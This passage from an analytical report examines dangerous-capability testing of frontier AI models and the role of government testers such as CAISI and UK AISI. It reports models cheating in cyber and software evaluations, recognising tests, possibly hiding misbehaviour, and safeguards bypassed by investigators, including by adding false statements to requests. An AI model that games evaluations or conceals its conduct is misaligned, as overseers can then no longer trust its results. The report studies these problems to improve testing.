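The companies did not announce a pause in their cryptography research. In their statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### What the disclosure says about voluntary reporting

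The episode is good evidence that companies will sometimes report serious findings when no law requires it. Anthropic had already done so in July, when it gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of research that included an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. Some of the laws under discussion might not have required the December report, because a duty to report serious incidents, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, might not cover a mathematical discovery that has harmed no one.

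However, reporting was easier in this case than in many others. The weaknesses threatened the companies' own systems and were not defects in a product that either company was selling. Each company also had reason to fear that a foreign laboratory would make the same discovery. A company would have much more to lose by reporting that a model it was about to launch could guide novices through attacks on hospitals. Outsiders also cannot check that the December report was prompt, because the companies withheld the dates.

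The arrangement also let two companies and a few officials decide what everyone else would know. The NSA might have preferred to keep such a weakness secret and exploit it, but in this case it publicly urged a rapid switch to the new standards. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns organisations that cryptography is developing faster than they are used to. They can begin the switch without knowing the details of the weakness, but they need those details to judge which systems to replace first.

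### Have real attacks increased?

The best evidence that attackers are using these abilities comes from the NCSC. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes its account of recent incidents in which AI agents searched organisations' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and quickly tried to exploit them. The attacks knocked some services offline and gave the attackers a foothold in others. The weaknesses were already known and the agents' tools were ordinary, but attackers could work faster, more persistently and more cheaply by using capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Whitehouse had called this kind of activity "the new normal" two weeks earlier.

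In the uplift formula, this is evidence of more attempts, but it is little evidence about the chance that each attempt succeeds or the damage it does. An automated attack on an old flaw fails against anyone who has installed the patch, so a large rise in attempts might cause only a small rise in break-ins. The rise could still do a lot of harm to organisations that rarely update their software. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and forecasts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

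Company reports of misuse don't establish how much models help with cyberattacks either. A catalogue of security research links Anthropic's September 2026 report to 37 labelled groups, some of which may not have been hackers. A company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it, even if the actual amount stays the same.

Defenders have gained most in finding flaws. The companies that signed the August letter said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the surge in recorded flaws at Anthropic's partners supports that claim. But each repaired flaw usually means another patch for customers to install, and attackers can use the patch to work out what the flaw was. A large bank can hire people to install patches, while a small hospital may fall further behind. Well-run organisations may therefore be getting safer while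 badly run ones become easier to attack.

Models have clearly made cyberattacks faster and cheaper, but nobody has yet shown that they have greatly increased the total damage. The lack of a disaster so far is only mildly reassuring, because the strongest models have had restricted access or safeguards, and open-weight models with similar abilities are only beginning to appear.

### What would settle it

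Better incident figures would help most. Insurers or governments could follow the same few thousand organisations from year to year and record how many suffer a break-in, what it costs them and whether investigators find signs of an AI agent. Counting break-ins rather than attempts would avoid mistaking a rise in failed attempts for a rise in harm. If break-ins and costs stayed flat while automated attempts multiplied, defenders would be keeping up.

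Researchers could also compare how soon attackers first exploit a flaw after its patch is published with how long users take to install the patch. If attacks began within two days while a typical hospital still took a month to install the patch, attackers would be gaining, even if software companies were finding more flaws than ever.

AISI plans to add active defenders and monitoring to its simulated networks. A trial on such a network could directly measure how much a model helps attackers by giving some human hackers a model and others only their usual tools. If novices with a model broke in about as often as professionals without one, many more people would be able to carry out a serious attack than can today. Officials could learn this before a model's release, whereas incident figures would show it only after the attacks had happened.

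## What a test can and cannot show

Test results do not directly measure how much harm a model's release would do. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. To block its release for that reason, an official has to conclude that the model really is good at virology, that it would help attackers more than the tools they already have, that this help would cause a certain amount of harm, and that the harm is too great to accept. Each conclusion can be wrong even if the earlier ones are right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments already rely partly on such tests for highly consequential release decisions.

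### From a score to an ability

The same model can get different scores on tests of the same thing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety varied by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format, and that a result in one format did not predict the size of the gap. One tester could find a model safe in 92% of cases and another could find the same model safe in 75%, without either making a mistake.

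Models also cheat, which can make them look more capable than they are. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read the records by hand before publishing a score, which slows them down.

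METR (2026) ran into the same problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
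|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

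Whether to count a success that broke the rules of a test depends on the test's purpose. A criminal doesn't care about those rules, so a model that gets into a system by a forbidden route has still shown a useful skill. But if it succeeded only by finding the answers in a badly built test, the same trick wouldn't work against a hospital's network.

### Counting attempts

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). A report that a model "failed" a task therefore means little unless it states the number of attempts.

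The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 its estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | In 50 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 13% | 51% | 76% |
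| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the table suggests, and one whose account the company suspends after three tries will do worse.

A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do something. After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row. There may not be time for that many attempts. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and they often share one connection that limits how much they can use it (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

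### From ability to uplift

A controlled trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model's ability helps people, but it needs enough participants. If 5% of people complete a task without a model and 10% complete it with one, the model has doubled their success. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people they need is roughly:

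**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.10, and the two constants come from the 5% and 80% standards. The answer is about 430 people in each group.

If a model doubled people's chances of success, researchers running a trial with only 75 people in each group would expect about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it. About 15% of the time, the group without the model would do at least as well as the group with it. A null result from a small trial therefore doesn't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that the largest laboratory trial so far had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few participants finished.

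*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level, 0.5% instead of 5%, for new claims about AI's effects. That would reduce false alarms but raise the number of participants needed in the example to about 730 per group. If the researchers could not recruit more people, they would miss more real effects.

After their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than seek a single yes-or-no answer, because regulators don't currently need one. Such descriptions can show where in a task a model helps. But regulators would need a yes-or-no answer if testing were compulsory and they could block releases.

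### From uplift to harm

No test of a model can measure how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage each success will do. Someone has to estimate both. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a simple multiplication:

**real-world harm = failure rate on the benchmark × how often the situation arises × harm per failure**

According to the paper, common jailbreak patterns appeared in about 1% of roughly 1.04 million real user queries. If 20% of jailbreaks succeed against a model, about 0.2% of its queries would end in a failure. This kind of estimate works reasonably well for frequent, minor harms, but it is little use for biological weapons, because a sample of a million queries will probably include nobody who is planning an epidemic.

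A more ambitious method breaks an attack into steps and puts a number on each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to produce statements such as "a score above this level gives 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does something similar by choosing a benchmark for each step, such as a coding test for writing malicious software, but predicts that the results will be noisy. Errors also multiply, so if the estimates of attempts, success and damage could each be three times too high or too low, the total could be off by a factor of 27.

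A forecast of cybercrime damage has the advantage that events can prove it wrong. If it predicts ten times as much damage and actual losses stay flat, researchers know they need to revise it. They can check it this way because there are many incidents every year, but they can't do the same with a forecast of an epidemic that has never happened.

### From harm to a threshold

A threshold turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or a no, and the answer can depend on who bears the burden of proof. One rule might block a model only if a trial shows that it helps attackers, while another might release it only if a trial has ruled out a doubling of their success. The main comparison in Hong and colleagues' trial was compatible with anything from models cutting success by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6, so officials would release those models under the first rule and hold them back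 under the second.

Ordinary scientific practice assumes there is no effect until the evidence shows one, because researchers worry most about announcing an effect that isn't there. Safety officials have more reason to worry about missing a danger, which could kill people, than about raising a false alarm, which delays a product. But demanding proof of safety could stop almost every release, since few developers could run a trial large enough to provide it. More data would narrow the range of plausible effects, but legislators or companies would still have to decide which mistake is worse.

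### Why tests usually understate ability

A model that completes a task without cheating can do the task, but one that fails may still succeed for someone more skilful or patient than the testers. A score is therefore usually a lower bound on what a model can do.

Uplift trials have the same difficulty because their participants may use the model badly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that participants often use AI less than researchers expected. Most of the specialists interviewed for it thought participants should have training in AI tools if the aim is to find the most a model can do.

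Safety precautions during testing can also lower a model's score. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it, but in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk tests, then resumed most of its work this autumn with tighter controls. The controls were necessary, but a model that does badly under them might do better for a criminal who gives it unrestricted access.

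A model can also become more useful after release without changing, because programmers build tools around it. They might connect it to a scientific database or to machines that automate laboratory work. Partly for this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Testers would have to repeat a test when such tools appeared.

None of this makes a test score a lower bound on harm, because a real target may have defenders that the test left out.

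### Models that recognise a test

Test results are less informative if a model behaves differently in a test than in ordinary use. It might answer more cautiously or perform below its ability. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are increasingly learning to recognize when someone is evaluating them.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows how testers who see only a model's answers can miss harmful behaviour that is common in real use. If something that triggers the behaviour appears in one in 100,000 test questions but one in 100 real ones, a tester who asks 10,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at all. In a service that handles a million questions a day, it would occur 10,000 times daily. The tester would gain more from making the questions realistic than from asking more of them.

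Models don't yet recognise every test. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), they did little better than chance at distinguishing records of AISI's real programming work from records its testing software produced on ordinary tasks. But when AISI asked, they could recognise tests of whether they would sabotage safety research. Testers can apparently make the setting look real, but a chance to do something dangerous may still show the model that it is being tested.

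*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which testers take the opening of real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. The test resembles ordinary use because most of its material comes from ordinary use. The method is hardest to apply to agents, since testers may have to rebuild the files and websites as they were during the original conversation. It could also miss a new ability that earlier users had no reason to ask about.

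A clean result can be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior, and they don't normally get that access before a release.

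### Testing safeguards

A company can train a capable model to refuse dangerous questions. Tests of the finished product will then find little danger, but the ability remains for anyone who gets past the safeguards or steals the model's parameters. *FUSE* (2026), a system for comparing models, gives the refusal rate and the severity of the answers separately, as well as multiplying them:

**average severity per question = (1 − refusal rate) × severity when the model answers**

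A model that refuses 95% of questions and averages 8 points of severity on the rest gets a combined score of 0.4, and so does a model that refuses only 20% but averages half a point. The score doesn't distinguish between them, although the first would be very dangerous without its safeguards and the second can't do much harm with or without them. The score is also in points on a marking scheme and is not a probability of harm.

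Testing a model's safeguards is different from measuring uplift, which is how much the model helps an attacker. In spring 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning physical attacks. The requests triggered safeguards on all four, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and had each plan in under 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the information was not new but that the models assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary reports no comparison group that planned the same attacks without AI. The exercise is strong evidence that the safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence of how much the models helped.

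### Why benchmarks wear out

In 2018, researchers introduced GLUE, a test of how well AI understands language, and a year later they considered it solved. They published a harder version in 2019, and models matched human performance on it within two years, according to TIME. Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

Harder tests can be expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 40 such flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, and each flaw would become less useful as soon as its details became public.

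Gray Swan keeps its questions private to keep them out of training data. That makes a benchmark last longer, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. A law that named a particular benchmark score as its threshold would face both problems and would probably need frequent revision.

### A framework for deciding

Researchers can make a test's results harder to dispute by agreeing in advance on what would count as a bad result. Gupta and colleagues tried to do this in Amazon's threshold-exceedance framework of July 2026, the basis of the company's large study of attack planning. They set rules for who takes part, which attacks count and how much improvement matters. Participants must be non-experts, usually with at least one relevant college course but no degree in the field. Only attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties count.

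The main criterion is the study's standard for a material improvement, including the minimum of 10% of the marking scale. There are three supporting criteria:

- Experts rate the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases.
- The model gives interactive technical instruction for more than 70% of the plans made with it.
- Experts think the plans are more likely to work than real plots have been in the past.

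The model has to meet all four for the framework to count it as providing uplift. Only the radiological results did.

The historical comparison rests on very few cases. Of 42 known radiological plots, three led to the use of a weapon, so the researchers set the radiological threshold at 7%. With so few plots, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 20%. The experts put the chance of success for model-assisted plans at 23%, which is above the top of that range, so the radiological finding holds. The thresholds for mass casualties are less reliable. None of the biological or radiological plots had caused 100 casualties, so the researchers had to base those thresholds on smaller incidents.

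A bigger problem is that averages can hide a large benefit to a few people. If a model gave two people in 100 a plan that was certain to work and did nothing for the rest, the average chance of success would rise by only two percentage points. That increase would not count as material under the framework, though two new attackers in every 100 people would be alarming. Far smaller increases would matter if a successful attack could start an epidemic. The framework also leaves out trained scientists, who may be better able to use a model's advice. And nobody can carry out the plans to check whether the experts are right.

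After the study, Amazon added safeguards that included training the model against the problems the study had found. A retest after such training is most convincing if it uses new scenarios, because the training can fix the known cases without fixing similar ones.

### Rules that need methods nobody has

The Institute for Security and Technology examined OpenAI's proposed federal rules in June and found that the most important duties rely on methods that "do not yet exist". It says there is no agreed way to measure a model's cyber or CBRN ability, let alone loss of control or the speed at which AI improves itself. OpenAI's blueprint would leave CAISI to develop the methods later, with the companies whose models it would assess. Definitions could also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

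The institute worries most that working state rules could disappear before the federal ones were usable, because Congress can override state laws with one act but building reliable tests takes years. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until the tests were ready.

The criticism is weaker for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Government testers already run the same simulated attacks on models from several companies, even though they have not agreed on what result would be too dangerous.

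### When a weak test is worse than none

Supporters of testing can reply that an imperfect test is better than no test. Amazon, for example, might have released its model unchanged without the study that produced the radiological result. Passing a test also makes it less likely that a model is dangerous. If one model in ten is dangerous and a test catches half of those with no false alarms, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous instead of 10%.

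But the reply depends on people keeping their other precautions. Suppose monitoring, account checks and a gradual release would together prevent half the harm from dangerous models, and that models caught by a test do no harm. In the table, harm with no protection is 100 units.

| Policy | Harm remaining |
|---|---|
| No test, precautions kept | 50 |
| Test catches 30% of the danger, precautions kept | 35 |
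| Test catches 30%, precautions dropped after a pass | 70 |
| Test catches 60%, precautions dropped after a pass | 40 |

A test makes things worse when it leads people to abandon precautions that would have prevented more danger than the test catches. Official approval makes this false assurance more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a government body using standards set by industry would lend its authority to what companies prefer, and that a more modest body would be better. OpenAI's blueprint would let a company release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. Customers might then trust the model because the law required an evaluation, without realising that CAISI had not finished it.

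Testers can reduce this risk by being open about the limits of their work. METR told readers not to treat its report on Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. Companies could likewise publish how many attempts they made, what tools the model had and which dangers they did not test. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers compared companies' reports with the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests and found that none met all its criteria.

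## What government testers add

Government testers have as much trouble with small samples and hidden abilities as anyone else. Advocates still want officials to test models, partly because officials don't profit when a model passes, and partly because officials know things about weapons that companies are not allowed to know. The second reason is strongest for nuclear weapons.

### Knowledge that is secret by law

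A company can hire a virologist to judge whether a model's answer about viruses is dangerous, but it can't do the same for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing or making them is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has released it. Officials have applied this rule even to people who worked only from public sources. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. It is unclear how the rule would apply to a design that a model worked out.

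If a model explains part of a bomb's design to an employee of an AI company, the employee may know enough physics to find the explanation plausible but can't check it against secret designs. A retired weapons designer might know at once whether it is right, but confirming it would reveal a secret. The company could train the model to refuse all such questions, but it still wouldn't know whether a harmless-looking answer about reactors gave away something important.

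The government has to take part in solving this problem, but officials don't have to run the tests themselves. They can give security clearances to company staff, or write a version of the secret information that companies are allowed to see.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

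After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, from 2025, explains how they worked around the secrecy. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation is about making weapons rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into the classifier. To protect its customers' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked the results.

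The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%.

Even a much lower false alarm rate would cause problems in real use, because almost every conversation about nuclear topics is innocent. If a million people asked about such topics and 100 of them wanted to build a weapon, the classifier might catch 95 of those 100. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and reviewers would have to read more than 100 conversations to find each real case.

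Anthropic has run the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which looks at flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Those questions are a fairer test than the invented prompts, though Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

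The project is good evidence that secret knowledge can improve a company's safeguards. Both sides took part voluntarily, so it doesn't show that compulsion is necessary. But a developer that refused to work with the NNSA could not get the same help by hiring someone else, so the case for a compulsory government test is strongest for nuclear weapons.

### How much nuclear danger models add

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is material rather than knowledge. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that few countries have. A terrorist group without the material can't build a bomb even with a perfect design, so a model that supplied the design would provide no uplift. A state that can make the material already has physicists to work on the design. A model's advice might matter most to a group that had stolen some material,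 or to a government in the early years of a weapons programme. Both cases are rare, but one explosion in a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so even a tiny increase in the chance of success deserves attention.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The material is easier to get than the material for a nuclear bomb, because hospitals and factories use it, but an attack would probably kill far fewer people. Its main effects would be fear, evacuation and a long clean-up. A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives some idea of the scale. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, four people died, and officials checked more than 100,000 others for contamination.

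Much of the knowledge about radiological weapons is public, so companies can study the danger without the NNSA. In Amazon's large study of attack planning, the model materially improved only the radiological plans. The secrecy argument is therefore strongest for nuclear bombs, where models probably add little to the danger, and weaker for radiological weapons, where there is some evidence that they help attackers.

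### Biology, chemistry and cyberattacks

An intelligence agency may know that a particular group tried to make a biological weapon and which step it failed at. Testers with that information could check whether a model would have got the group past that step. Governments also own suitable laboratories, and Los Alamos ran one of the two laboratory trials with novices. Governments have less of an advantage in expertise, because most of the science behind biological weapons is in journals and textbooks, and much of the rest is practical skill that private virologists also have. AI companies can hire those virologists, and researchers outside government built the Virology Capabilities Test.

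In chemistry, CAISI has shared the work with a private company. In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have harmless or harmful uses. It is the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI that began in February 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed expertise on risk and the ability to bring people together, while Scale knew how to build tests.

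Scale tried the questions on about 30 models. They typically got half right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. These results are useful, but a private company could probably have produced them without secret knowledge.

Companies may know as much as the state about cyberattacks. The NSA once dominated cryptography, but OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed in December and then told the government about them. A company can also measure how often its model breaks into a simulated network. But officials likely know more about what foreign hackers can already do and which secret or critical systems an attack would reach, so they are better placed to estimate how much a model would help attackers, how much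 harm would result, and what test result is too dangerous. That is an argument for letting the NSA set a threshold, but others could still do most of the testing.

### CAISI and UK AISI

A government tester can be useful even if it knows no more than the developers. It doesn't depend on their fees, and it can compare unreleased models from several companies, which rivals would not share with each other. Its usefulness depends on its staff, its funding and its freedom to report what it finds.

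| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Annual budget** | $10 million | £66 million |
| **Staff** | Probably a few dozen | About 100 or more |
| **Access before release** | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Voluntary, and vulnerable to American objections |
| **Links to secret work** | Leads a taskforce of federal agencies | Works with British national security agencies |
| **Public reports** | Largely stopped since June 2026 | Continuing |

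The American budget figure comes from an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the budget at about one-eighth of Britain's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap, with the British body having almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The estimates may cover different things, but by either one, the country with most of the leading AI companies has a much smaller testing body.

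CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers sometimes give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Testers can use those versions to measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses.

CAISI also borrows experts from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its members include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, some of whose staff can test models in classified settings, as the NNSA did with Claude. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes the taskforce's focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Borrowing makes sense for a small centre that needs a nuclear physicist one month and a virologist the next. But those experts answer to their own agencies,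 which may need them elsewhere just as a company is about to release a model.

UK AISI relies more on its own staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They got models to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. This shows that the models' safeguards were weak, but not necessarily that the instructions would work. UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, though it must share them with other researchers.

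Besides scoring new models, UK AISI has recently studied safeguards. In October it reported that removing dangerous data before training made open-weight protein models safer and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training could undo the effect. Another study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools won't protect anyone for long. Few companies have much reason to study safeguards for other people's models, so this may be some of the most useful work a government tester does.

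### A change to Anthropic's safeguards

The two bodies have also worked together on Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government red-teamers attacked the classifiers before and after release. In one case, they found that adding false statements to a request could get it past the classifiers. Anthropic then fixed the weakness.

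This is better evidence of the testers' value than a count of evaluations, because the product changed. But the testers needed skill, time and access to find this weakness, and apparently no secret information, so a private team with the same access might have found it too. Anthropic also chose to publish the episode, and a company has less reason to publicise a warning it ignored, so the published successes can't show how often developers act on what officials tell them.

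### The halt on CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while the government carried out the president's new executive order. The article also describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public learns.

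Later evidence largely supports the report. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In November the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The halt was not complete, since CAISI and UK AISI published a joint evaluation in July that included the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Scale released DualChem in October.

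There is a reasonable case for some secrecy about American models, since a detailed report could help foreign hackers or expose the classified benchmark. But those risks don't justify withholding results on Chinese open-weight models, which foreign governments can download and test themselves. Withholding them would also leave most users of these models unwarned. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses decide whether to use them.

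### The US-first request

For a while, the US government also kept a new model from Britain's testers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to UK AISI. This first looked like the company's own decision, but two weeks later Politico revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them.

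The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and added a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations.

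The security argument against giving UK AISI a model has some merit. A model that finds flaws in software could find them in American systems, and UK AISI works with agencies that have their own reasons to look for such flaws. But Britain is a close ally, and giving its testers a model is very different from releasing it to the public.

Testing in sequence also takes longer. If each government needs three weeks, testing one after the other takes six weeks instead of three. A company unwilling to wait that long would cut the second test short or skip it. Because the policy put CAISI first and CAISI had largely stopped publishing, the public could have been left with no government findings.

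The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. He also said, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law requiring tests before sale in Britain would give the institute more leverage, though a company under pressure from Washington could respond by delaying its British release.

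### Pay and computing power

At $300,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The tokens that OpenAI bought for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack would have cost CAISI 4% of that budget. A government tester that needs free computing from the companies it tests is not fully independent of them.

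Limiting a test's computing budget can also produce the wrong answer. In July UK AISI warned that tests with a small computing budget may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded government test could therefore clear a model that a rich or patient attacker could use to do serious damage.

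IFP, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need up to $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. That includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, the largest item, and $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running evaluations. The total is close to UK AISI's budget and much smaller than the losses that advocates of testing fear. With more money, CAISI could buy computing power quickly, but federal salary limits would still make it hard to hire people whom AI companies want.

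### Political direction

Politics can make hiring harder still. In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run CAISI. He lost the job after four days, when White House officials objected to his links with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now its acting director. The people who understand frontier models best have usually worked for a company that makes them, and what happened to Burns may deter them from taking the job.

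Officials can reasonably worry that a former Anthropic employee might judge the company's models too kindly out of loyalty, but they could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic and let him run the rest of the centre.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI reports informally to a White House office, which creates another risk. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. With more money and less freedom, CAISI might run better tests but tell the public less about them. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, so an administration can weaken it without asking Congress.

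Congress could reduce these risks by giving the director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to publish a short summary of each evaluation, with weapons details removed. UK AISI already publishes scores for dangerous abilities while withholding some of what it knows.

Another option is a body outside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by developers or vendors they choose. That overlooks UK AISI, but is closer to the truth in the United States while CAISI's findings stay private. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund private evaluators, which would make them less dependent on developers. It would still need the NNSA for evaluations involving nuclear weapons.

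## Which models a test before release misses

A test before release covers only models that a company is about to offer to the public, and only where the government has some power over that company. It does much less about open-weight models, foreign models, models that a company keeps for its own staff, and stolen copies. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

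### Open-weight models

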